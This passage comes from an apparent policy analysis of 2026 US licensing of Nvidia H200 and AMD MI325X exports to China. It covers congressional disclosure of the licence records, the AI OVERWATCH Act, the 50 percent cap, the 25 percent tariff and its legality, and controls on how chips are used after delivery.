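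Commerce and the chipmakers responded mainly by describing the procedure. A BIS spokesperson said licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". John Rizzo of Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Nvidia also said its shipments were legal and authorised, and AMD said it complies with export law.

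These replies may all be true, but they don't explain why Tencent was an acceptable customer. Nvidia can fairly say that this was the government's decision, but the Commerce Department can't use that defence. It could argue instead that the policy was supposed to keep Chinese developers using American technology, and that a ban on every company on the Pentagon's list would have excluded several of the biggest, including Tencent and Alibaba. That would mean saying openly that the commercial aim outweighed the Pentagon's warning, and nobody from the department said so in the published responses.

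### How the records became public

Licence applications are normally confidential under section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act. They list prices, customers and technical details that companies don't want competitors to see.

The same section requires BIS to give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee on request. This covers applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision. Meeks and Warren used this power in their December letter, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), from the Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks. They asked for the information by 12 January 2026 and a briefing before BIS approved any H200 licence. BIS announced its new rule on 13 January.

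One senior member from either party can demand the records, but the committee may make confidential material public only if it decides that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the November release as an act of its chairman's authority, but its members voted on it the same day.

The 2026 release had a partial precedent in 2023, when an earlier chairman, Michael McCaul, released licensing figures for Chinese companies on the Entity List, covering the first three months of 2022. The committee announced them under the headline *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023). BIS responded in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that it honours such requests when they come from the right members. McCaul's figures were totals, so they didn't show how many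 chips a particular company was allowed to buy. The committee calls the 2026 release the most detailed in the history of the Act.

The release came six months after the latest approval it covers, and by then Nvidia had already stopped shipping. The power to demand records lets Congress find out what BIS has done, but not stop a sale.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution, which Mast compared to the way Congress reviews foreign sales of military equipment. The act would also write the licence requirement for advanced chips into law and set two thresholds of computing power. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and could not export chips above the higher one to countries of concern.

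The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, about a week after BIS eased its policy. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes an unusually public quarrel among Republicans before the vote. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post on X saying the bill would handicap Trump's strategy towards China. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s, but that he himself advised the opposite.

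Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted present, objected on more practical grounds that the bill would begin to turn Congress into a regulator, and said that "Congress is not a good regulator." He also worried that a review at the end of the process would hold up chip production, and suggested moving it to the start. That seems sensible, because members would then have the buyer's name before BIS and the exporter had spent months on the application.

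Democrats supported the bill although it did less than they wanted. Meeks had introduced a separate bill to ban H200 sales to countries of concern outright, but said Mast's version would at least delay those sales and block Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two years or more.

The bill's main weakness, as with arms sales, is that a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Congress has never managed to block an arms sale this way. A president who wants to sell chips to Tencent would veto a resolution against the sale. In practice the bill would probably work by delaying and publicising sales, because members would hear about a sale before it went through and could make it embarrassing.

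By early December 2026 the bill was still not law. Its best chance was the annual defence authorisation act. Congress passes that act almost every year, so members try to attach proposals that might fail on their own. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that the November revelations had prompted a push to include stricter chip controls in the defence bill.

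A provision in one chamber's version of a bill may not become law. The year before, the final act left out a provision that would have made chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones, although it had supporters in both parties. Nvidia had opposed it. BIS then put a similar requirement into the January 2026 rule, which calls for certification that exports won't delay American orders.

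The November elections improved the bill's prospects, even if this Congress doesn't pass it. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they will control the committees that can demand and publish licensing records, including any for the months after 11 May. Blocking a sale to a particular Chinese customer would still be difficult. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join Democrats in voting against Trump.

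## How many chips could be sold

Press reports gave very different figures for how many H200s Nvidia could sell to China, partly because they ran together three separate limits:

- Total exports of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped for use in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. This limit had no number attached, but strict enforcement could stop sales well below the cap.
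- Each licence set a maximum quantity for a buyer. The January 2026 rule gave no figure for this, so officials chose it themselves.

### The 50 percent cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worded the cap in two ways. The rule's introduction compares shipments of the product to China and Macau with shipments for American use. The binding text compares computing power, measured in TPP. It limits the total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau to half the total TPP of the same chips shipped to American customers between the product's launch and the date of the licence application.

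If every H200 has the same TPP, both methods give the same answer. The answers would differ if Nvidia sold a slower version in China under the same name. If it had shipped 1 million H200s in the United States and then exported a version with half the TPP, counting chips would allow 500,000 exports, while counting TPP would allow 1 million. But the binding text identifies the product by its TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications, so BIS could treat the slower version as a new chip with no American sales and therefore a cap of zero.

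Which exports count toward the cap matters more. The law firm Covington (2026) described the cap as applying to chips exported "under the license". On that reading, Nvidia could compare its exports under each licence separately with half of its American shipments, and its total exports under 17 licences could far exceed that half. IAPS reads the cap as a limit on everything exported since launch. IAPS is probably right, because the clause doesn't contain Covington's phrase and the introduction refers to aggregate shipments of the product.

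The cap is also less firm than it sounds, because BIS can still approve a sale above it under the presumption of denial.

### Would the approved chips fit under it?

The cap applies to exports, so BIS could approve more chips than the cap allowed without anyone breaking the rule, as long as the makers didn't ship them all. Nvidia could export all 579,868 of its approved chips only if twice that number, about 1.16 million H200s, had already shipped for American use.

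Nvidia confidentially reports its American shipments to BIS, so outsiders must estimate them. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. It assumes that 2 million of these were H200s and that 85 percent of the H200s, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. That puts the cap at half that number, 850,000. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the cap between 787,000 and 1 million, and McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* puts it at around 1 million.

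Nvidia's approvals fit under all of these estimates. They would exceed the cap only if American H200 shipments were about a third lower than CNAS estimates, which they could be, since the split between H200s and older Hopper chips is partly a guess. Actual shipments to China stayed far below the cap. The roughly 20,000 chips known to have reached ByteDance and Tencent would require only 40,000 American sales.

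AMD's approvals are much harder to explain. To export the 300,000 approved chips, AMD would have to ship 600,000 MI325Xs for American use. According to the Epoch AI data that CNAS used, AMD had sold MI325Xs with the combined computing power of 97,000 H200s, which works out at about 73,000 chips worldwide. Half of that is less than 37,000, so a single AMD licence of average size, 75,000 chips, would be about twice the cap.

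It's hard to see how these applications qualified for the easier review unless AMD had sold far more MI325Xs than Epoch AI estimated, or BIS expected AMD to ship only what the cap allowed. The published accounts of the records don't show whether either was the case.

The cap may also explain why BIS approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to export. Exporting all of them would have required nearly 6.9 million American sales, more than all the Hopper chips Nvidia had sold worldwide. In a single application on 19 December 2025, Nvidia asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is more than half of CNAS's estimate of the cap for all of China, although Nvidia applied almost a month before BIS published the rule.

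The cap could rise as American customers bought more H200s, but probably not by much. IAPS expected it to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, based on Nvidia's production in 2024. But the Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025, down from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. If all 23,000 had been H200s for American customers, they would have raised the cap by 11,500 chips.

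### American orders and factory capacity

Nvidia also had to certify that the exports would not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". This covered orders for Blackwell chips as well as H200s.

A separate certification covered foundries, which make chips for other companies. Nvidia had to certify that making chips for China would not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The wording isn't limited to Nvidia's own products, so it would also protect American users of the chips that TSMC makes for Google and Amazon.

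BIS gave no method for testing either claim. The Institute for Progress proposed one in March 2026 and got different answers for chips already in stock and chips still to be made.

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and had made another 250,000 by early March. With new sales so low, the Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that exporting this stock would deprive American customers. But companies still wanted to rent H200s, and the typical rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour to about $4.00 during 2025. Chinese buyers were also reportedly paying around $27,000 a chip, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets, although large American customers may negotiate lower prices.

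The Institute for Progress would count a sale as harmful if even one American customer wanted the chip at the Chinese price and couldn't get it. This is stricter than the rule's test, which is whether exports delay orders. A company that might have bought H200s at a discount but never ordered any hasn't had an order delayed. So Nvidia could probably sell from existing stock and truthfully certify that it was delaying no orders.

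New production is a different matter. The H200 competes with newer chips for three things that were all scarce in 2026:

- Wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes processors. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for one of its most advanced types was three times what it could supply.
- High-bandwidth memory. All three major suppliers had sold their capacity through 2026.
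- Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one product. TSMC had more orders than it could fill through at least the middle of the year.

Nvidia's behaviour is good evidence that these shortages forced it to choose between Chinese and American customers. When it stopped making H200s in early March to wait for Beijing's approval, it reportedly moved the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips for American customers. Later that month Jensen Huang said Nvidia would restart H200 production for China, but said of demand for Blackwell and Rubin chips that "we are going to be short". These statements are difficult to reconcile with a certificate that new H200s would take nothing from American customers.

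Making H200s for China could reduce computing power elsewhere by more than China gains. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, uses the same memory stacks as the H200 but needs a third more of them. If memory makers can't increase supply, making 100,000 H200s would mean making about 75,000 fewer B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's 8-bit computing power, so every H200 made for China would reduce computing power elsewhere by about 1.7 H200s' worth (0.75 × 2.3). CSIS's *Export Controls* describes the same concern among analysts.

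The figure of 1.7 assumes that all the lost B200s would have gone to American customers. About three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If the B200s were distributed the same way, the United States would lose computing power equal to about 1.3 H200s for each chip made for China, which is still more than China gains.

However, the wording gave Nvidia some leeway. BIS didn't define normal lead times, so if customers already wait a year for Blackwell chips, a year's wait might count as normal. The foundry certification is also in the future tense, so Nvidia could make H200s for China first, apply for licences afterwards and argue that nothing "will" be diverted because the chips already exist. Its stock in March was large enough to cover all 579,868 chips that BIS approved by May.

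### Could anyone check the certificates?

An outsider couldn't properly check the certificates without Nvidia's order book, prices and delivery dates, as well as private information from TSMC and the memory suppliers about which customers get their capacity. Public statements and sales estimates can help indicate whether a certificate is plausible, but they can't show whether a particular order arrived late because of shipments to China.

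BIS is better placed because it can ask Nvidia for its records, and the Institute for Progress drew up questions for BIS to use. IAPS doubts this would be enough. It thinks BIS would depend on complaints from delayed American customers, who would have to connect their delay to a sale to China. The foundries would have no reason to complain.

McGuire argues that the Commerce Department would find it difficult or impossible to prove that a certificate was knowingly false. He thinks enforcing the rule faithfully would probably block most or all exports. CNAS also thought the supply condition looked impossible to meet credibly. Both make a strong case about new production, but they seem to underestimate how many chips Nvidia already had that American customers weren't buying.

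### 75,000 or 100,000 chips for each company

PC Gamer, citing Bloomberg, described a plan to limit each customer to 75,000 chips, including any from AMD. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted about twice as many. Accounts of Reuters's May report differ on what the 75,000 limit covered. TrendForce (2026) described it as a limit for each customer, whether buying directly or through an intermediary, while The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* described it as a limit for each licence.

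The later figure of 100,000 comes only from the Financial Times's August article. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* and Tom's Hardware both summarised that article.

The BIS records support a limit of 75,000 chips per licence. No Nvidia licence in them exceeds that number, and AMD's four approvals average exactly 75,000. Tencent's group total of 150,000 is consistent with Bloomberg's report that very large Chinese firms would probably apply as several customers. The limit therefore did little to stop one corporate group from buying much more.

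For licences approved by 11 May, 75,000 is the better figure. The Financial Times reported 100,000, but no published licence supports that number. It may be right for a later period, because BIS could have raised the limit between May and August. The newspaper's sources may instead have added together several licences for one company, though Tencent's total of 150,000 doesn't match 100,000 either.

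### What the chips would add to China's computing power

Several analysts compared the permitted exports with what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. The table converts both into H200-equivalents, the number of H200s with the same computing power. The IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* and McGuire's article give percentage increases, from which their figures for Chinese output are calculated. The Institute for Progress's figure is calculated from its estimate that the exports would be about four times domestic production.

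| Source | Permitted exports | Chinese output in 2026 | Exports as a multiple of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 |
| IAPS | about 890,000 | less than 360,000 | more than 2.5 |
| McGuire | 1 million | 400,000 | 2.5 |
| Institute for Progress | up to 1 million | about 250,000 | about 4 |

The differences come mostly from estimates of Chinese production. CNAS averaged two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer model. CNAS warned that output could be much higher if China solved the shortage.

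These forecasts look low beside Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips. If those chips average about half the H200's TPP, like the Ascend 950, they are equivalent to around 750,000 H200s, nearly double CNAS's estimate. The permitted exports would then add the equivalent of slightly more than a year of Huawei's production.

All the estimates also assume that China takes the full amount within a year, and they leave out most of the chips it already had. The deliveries known from August add only about 5 percent to CNAS's figure for Chinese output. Beijing was reportedly considering a total of fewer than 200,000 chips (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026), which would add about 50 percent.

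CNAS concluded that the full permitted volume would be enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time, and that the exports would erode America's main advantage in AI. But it accepted that the American lead would widen if China's allowance stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year. McGuire wanted to ban the sales altogether and was particularly worried about the formula. A 50 percent cap applied to Nvidia's newer GB300 in 2027 could allow 2.5 million chips and raise the computing power China installed that year by more than 1,000 percent.

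The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, drew the opposite conclusion before BIS published the rule. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that the sales would take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep China's leading AI companies dependent on American technology. On this view, a large volume of sales is an advantage, and ITIF criticised the administration's 25 percent fee as an obstacle.

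The two sides make different assumptions about what Chinese companies would do without the H200. ITIF argues that H200 sales take money from Chinese chipmakers, which is true only if companies buy H200s instead of Huawei chips. In that case, China's net gain would be smaller than the table suggests. The critics assume that companies would buy H200s in addition to everything Huawei can make. The critics are probably closer to the truth for 2026, because Huawei was short of memory and could sell all the chips it made even with H200s on the market. ITIF's argument is stronger over several years, if H200 sales leave Huawei with fewer orders and less money to build its next chips.

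## Testing in the United States and the 25 percent tariff

The 25 percent fee that ITIF criticised was charged as a tariff on chips entering the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so there is no commercial reason to send chips bound for China through the United States. The tariff applied to them because the January 2026 rule required each shipment to be tested by an American laboratory and then exported from the United States.

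### The route of one chip

An H200 sold to a Chinese company under the rule went through five steps:

1. TSMC made the processor in Taiwan.
2. An importer brought the finished chip into the United States and owed the tariff on entry.
3. An independent laboratory took a sample from the batch and measured its performance.
4. The laboratory certified the results to Nvidia, which filed the certificate with BIS.
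5. Nvidia exported the chip to the buyer named on the licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, whatever tests they had passed. The whole shipment therefore had to pass through the United States, even if only a sample needed testing. Nvidia could not fly a few dozen H200s to an American laboratory and send the rest straight from Taiwan to China.

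The rule's introduction says that testing must happen in the United States, but the binding text says "the customs territory of the United States". The difference probably matters for the tariff, because American law generally treats foreign-trade zones, where importers can hold goods without paying duty, as outside the customs territory. A laboratory in one of these zones would not qualify, even though it is in the United States.

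### What the laboratory checks

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. It needs the expertise to confirm that the chip's computing power, memory and interconnect specifications don't exceed those in the licence application.

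BIS set these criteria but no procedure for approving laboratories in advance. The exporter chooses one and gives BIS its name and address. Presumably the exporter also pays the fee, so the laboratory has some reason to please it. To guard against this, BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, by writing to an exporter or posting a notice on its website. Any exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it notifies BIS that it has chosen a qualified replacement. The rule doesn't say what happens to licences already granted, but each shipment needs a certificate from a qualified laboratory, so exports under them would presumably stop too.

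Every shipment needs a review, but the laboratory can test a "representative sampling" of the chips. BIS did not specify a sample size. Testing a handful of chips would reveal a fault shared by the whole batch, but a few faster chips mixed in with the H200s would be much harder to find. If 1 percent of the chips in a large shipment exceeded the declared specifications, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 60 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 would include none about 5 percent of the time.

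The test can't show who will use a chip or for what purpose. An H200 bound for a military research institute gives the same readings as one bound for an online retailer. The test also happens before the chip leaves the United States, so it can't detect whether the buyer later resells the chip or rents it out.

Even for its stated purpose, the test probably adds little. It could catch an altered version sold under the H200's name. But Nvidia publishes the H200's specifications and sells the same chip to American customers, who would notice if the figures were badly wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) quotes press reporting that it was "widely accepted" that the government wanted the review so it could collect its 25 percent. The requirement to move entire shipments when only a sample needs testing is good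 evidence for that view.

### From a share of sales to a tariff

When Trump announced the H200 policy in December 2025, he promised the government 25 percent but did not say exactly what the percentage applied to. The White House then said it would collect the money as a tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for a "security review". heise online's *AI Chips for China* described the review as a way to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

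Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11002, which the Federal Register published as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff and the BIS rule both took effect on 15 January. Trump acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods if the Commerce Secretary finds that those imports threaten national security.

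The Secretary had reported to Trump on 22 December that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. He recommended imposing a narrow tariff immediately and broader tariffs after trade negotiations.

The official explanation for the tariff concerned American manufacturing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X but doesn't mention China. Trump said more directly that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value", as quoted in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026), an article by a lawyer at an AI safety advocacy group.

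The tariff covers a product in any of three customs categories for computer units and parts if it is or contains a chip whose computing power and memory bandwidth both fall in one of two ranges.

| Chip | Its TPP | Taxed TPP range | Its memory bandwidth | Taxed bandwidth range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,800 GB/s | 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 20,800 to 21,100 | 6,000 GB/s | 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s |

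The tariff covers a much narrower range of chips than the export rule, although Morgan Lewis described the two as having the same performance thresholds. BIS would consider licensing any qualifying chip below its two limits, so a chip with a TPP of 18,000 could get a licence and enter the United States without incurring this tariff. The tariff also applies to servers that contain a taxed chip, apparently on the value of the whole server, which gives Nvidia a reason to import chips separately.

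Imports for the following uses are exempt:

- Data centres in the United States.
- Repairs and replacements carried out in the United States.
- Research and development in the United States.
- American startups.
- Consumer and civil industrial uses outside data centres.
- The American public sector.
- Any other use that the Commerce Secretary decides will strengthen the American technology supply chain or related manufacturing.

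None of the listed uses covers a chip that enters the United States for testing and then goes to China. A note by the law firm White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, concludes that the tariff would be unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

That is probably right in practice, but the exemptions have a gap. The proclamation defines an American data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. An established company installing H200s in a smaller facility would need another exemption. It could probably use the research and development exemption, which covers applying knowledge systematically to produce useful services. Still, some domestic buyers might have to pay the tariff, and the government can cite that possibility in court.

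Trump's proclamation also rules out drawback for this tariff, the refund importers can often claim on duty paid for goods they later export. The importer pays the tariff before the laboratory has tested the chips and before Beijing has decided whether to let them in. If Beijing refuses, the importer can't recover the duty by exporting the chips elsewhere.

The tariff did not apply to chips that entered the United States before 15 January, so Nvidia could have tested and exported any of its stock that was in the country by then without paying. The number of chips in that stock is not public.

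### The tariff on one chip

Chinese buyers were reportedly paying around $27,000 for an H200 in early 2026. A 25 percent tariff on that price would be $6,750, leaving Nvidia with $20,250 before its other costs. But the tariff applies to the chip's value at import, which may differ from what the Chinese buyer pays. The table shows how much a different import value would change these figures, using a hypothetical value in the last row.

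| Assumption | Import value | Tariff | Tariff as a share of the $27,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import value equals the buyer's price | $27,000 | $6,750 | 25% |
| Buyer's price includes the tariff | $21,600 | $5,400 | 20% |
| Importer declares a much lower value | $10,000 | $2,500 | 9% |

Trump's 25 percent of sales and the proclamation's 25 percent tariff are the same amount only in the first row.

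The totals are uncertain for the same reason. Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters. If import values matched the sales figure and the tariff applied to every product, the government would have collected $600 million. If the $2.4 billion included the tariff, the total would have been $480 million.

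The sales figure also suggests that Nvidia shipped far more chips than the roughly 20,000 reported in August. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion in sales would equal about 89,000 chips. The number could be lower if the total includes servers or other equipment.

The importer owes the tariff, but Nvidia could try to recover it by charging Chinese customers more. Dong notes that Nvidia had said it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of an earlier 15 percent fee on the H20, and expects the same to hold for the H200. Prices weakly support this. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying less than H200s cost on American online markets, which would be surprising if Nvidia had added 25 percent to its usual price. However, large Chinese companies may have had volume discounts, so they could still have been paying part of the tariff.

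### Is it an export tax?

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied this Export Clause to more than the goods themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany shipped goods, and twice rejected taxes on marine insurance for exports. But it allowed an income tax on a company whose main business was exporting, because the tax applied to corporations generally. The tariff's legality under the clause therefore depends largely on whether the government is taxing the H200s because they are being exported.

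Dong argues that they do. The chips enter the country only because the government requires it, and nearly everyone who imports the same chips for use in the United States is exempt. Dong also cites the Supreme Court's view that how a tax works in practice matters more than what it is called. On this argument, collecting the money at the port of entry doesn't change what the government is taxing.

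The government could reply that the tariff is a tax on imports in substance as well as in name. A few American buyers might have to pay it, while an H200 made in the United States and exported to China would not be subject to it. Either case would help show that the tariff does not depend on exporting. But the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any domestic buyer would pay the tariff, or whether any of the chips bound for China would be made in the United States.

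The government would also struggle to defend the tariff as a charge for a service. The Export Clause permits such charges only if they match the service fairly closely, but the testing laboratory collects its own fee, and the tariff on a chip is the same whether or not the laboratory tests it.

Critics seem to have the stronger case, and sending the chips through the United States has helped it. The earlier 15 percent fee covered H20s shipped from abroad, so the government could say that they weren't exports from an American state. Bringing the H200s into the United States let the government tax them as imports, but it could no longer use that defence.

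In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress separately barred the government from charging a fee "in connection with" its handling of an export licence application. Dong calls the tariff the price of getting into the licensing channel. The government can answer that BIS doesn't collect the tariff, and that an applicant who doesn't import a chip doesn't pay it. The words "in connection with" are broad enough to make this a close question, and the Congressional Research Service found no court decisions interpreting them.

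Critics also dispute whether Section 232 authorises the tariff. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the president could use Section 232 to impose charges on imports. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act didn't authorise tariffs, and contrasted that law with Section 232, which does. But tariffs under Section 232 have to adjust imports that threaten national security, and the Secretary found that America depends on foreign chips to meet its own demand. Chips that stop in America for a test on their way to China don't help meet that demand.

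The timing is also awkward for the government, because Trump announced the 25 percent charge on 8 December, two weeks before the Secretary delivered the report that was supposed to justify it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs" rather than imposing tariffs to adjust imports. In the government's favour, courts have traditionally given presidents some deference on tariffs, and a tariff on foreign-made chips could in theory encourage companies to make their export chips in the United States.

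Congress could settle the disputes over licence fees and Section 232 by changing the relevant laws, but it couldn't authorise an export tax, because the Constitution's ban on such taxes also applies to Congress.

### Who would sue?

No court had ruled on the tariff when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the question in March 2026. The closest case was a January lawsuit in Delaware, in which two Nvidia shareholders argued that the law forbids payments for export licences. They sought access to company records and did not ask the court to cancel the tariff.

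Nvidia had an obvious financial interest in challenging the 25 percent tariff, but suing was risky. If it won, the government could respond by refusing the licences, and Nvidia would lose its sales to China. Chinese buyers faced much the same risk.

Dong argues that many others could bring a case, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, American buyers facing delays, and states that collect less tax because Nvidia's profits are lower. To sue in federal court, each would have to show that the policy harms it and that a ruling could remedy that harm. For most of them, the harm comes from the chip sales rather than the tariff. Cancelling only the tariff would make those sales more profitable and could leave a rival chipmaker worse off.

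Dong responds that Trump granted the licences in return for the money, so a ruling against the payment should also undo the licences. Trump's statements support this, but a court could reasonably decide that the licences would survive without the tariff. States have a simpler claim, because their loss would come from the tariff itself. They would still need to show that Nvidia absorbed at least part of the tariff and therefore owed them less tax.

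## Controls on use after delivery

The laboratory test happens before a chip leaves the United States. To control how Chinese companies used their H200s after delivery, the US government relied almost entirely on the buyers' promises. Nvidia had to collect descriptions and assurances from the buyer and file them before export, but the January 2026 rule set no schedule of checks after that.

### What Nvidia had to get from the buyer

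The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required three things about the buyer's site and the people who would use the chips:

- A description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, the checks by which a chip's owner establishes who is using it, including over the internet.
- A description of the physical security at the buyer's site.
- A list of the intended remote users in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and of users elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those places.

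Remote users are customers who rent access to the chips through a cloud service without possessing them. They matter here because several approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, run large cloud businesses.

Nvidia also had to confirm that no barred party would get remote access to the chips. BIS barred companies on the Entity List, parties under certain US sanctions, and military or military-intelligence end users. Being on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies did not by itself bar a company, so a licensed cloud company could presumably rent H200s to Baidu or BYD.

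If the buyer or another end user rented out computing power, Nvidia had to verify two more promises, and it could do this by asking the buyer:

- They would not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users.
- They would not give a barred party remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware, so a military laboratory could benefit from an H200 without logging in to one.

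In the rule's introduction, BIS called for "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, but the binding text requires only a description of them and sets no minimum standard. The same is true of physical security. If a buyer accurately described a weak procedure, Nvidia would still meet the requirement, but BIS could refuse the licence.

The list of remote users also goes out of date quickly. It covers intended users at the time of the application, and the rule has no procedure for updating it, but a cloud company gains and loses customers every day. A customer can also be added to the Entity List after it starts renting, so screening customers only when they open an account isn't enough.

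Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it did this with a model trained on licensed H200s, it would seem to break the promise about weights, because it couldn't name everyone who might download the model. BIS might authorise publication, but even that isn't clear from the wording. The rule forbids passing weights to users whom the licence didn't name "or without authorization from BIS", which leaves it uncertain whether naming the users is enough or BIS must also agree.

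The promise covers only buyers and end users that offer computing as a service, so a company that trains models on its own H200s and rents nothing out appears not to be bound by it. The ban on military use would still apply to that company. It's hard to see why BIS would worry about weights leaving a cloud company but not about weights leaving a laboratory.

Read strictly, the last promise would require a company like ByteDance to stop every Entity List company from using any chatbot ByteDance had trained on H200s, even through other companies' apps. A business with a mass-market chatbot could block accounts that obviously belonged to those companies, but it couldn't realistically do much more.

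### Promises before export, checks after it

BIS's promise to check the certifications routinely is more useful for some certifications than for others. Before export, an official can check whether a buyer's data centre exists and has guards, but not who will log in to it months later.

For the period after delivery, the rule itself doesn't require any of the following:

- Regular reports from the buyer.
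- Audits or inspections.
- Logs showing who used the chips.
- A signal from the chip showing where it is.

The general export regulations require companies to keep records for five years. But Nvidia's records would mostly contain what the buyer had told it, and little about what happened in the data centre.

BIS has stronger control over resale. A company that wants to transfer its H200s to another company in China needs a separate licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse. A buyer that resells the chips without that licence directly violates US export law, as well as breaking an assurance it gave through Nvidia.

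American officials can inspect sites in China only with Beijing's cooperation. In these visits, which BIS calls end-use checks, an export control officer goes to the address on the licence to see whether the goods are there and whether the company is using them as it said it would. China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits, so the company knows the inspectors are coming.

Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put that company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. This gives China a reason to allow the check eventually, but a company could use the delay to move anything it wants to hide.

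Individual licences may set stricter terms than the rule, because BIS can attach conditions to any licence. Nvidia has described the conditions on its H200 licences as strict. The licences are confidential, and the published accounts of the November records don't give their conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS required audits or usage reports from particular buyers.

In February 2026, Reuters reported that the US government was ready to let ByteDance buy H200s, but that Nvidia had not agreed to the proposed conditions, which included know-your-customer (KYC) requirements. Nvidia responded that KYC wasn't the problem and that the conditions had to be commercially practical. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators the same month that the terms were very detailed and that Nvidia must live with them.

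On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The dispute over terms may have contributed, although Beijing's reluctance would probably have been enough to prevent sales by itself. BIS had approved sales to about ten companies by May, so the two sides must have agreed on some terms, but it isn't publicly known which of them gave way.

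### If a cloud customer shares its access

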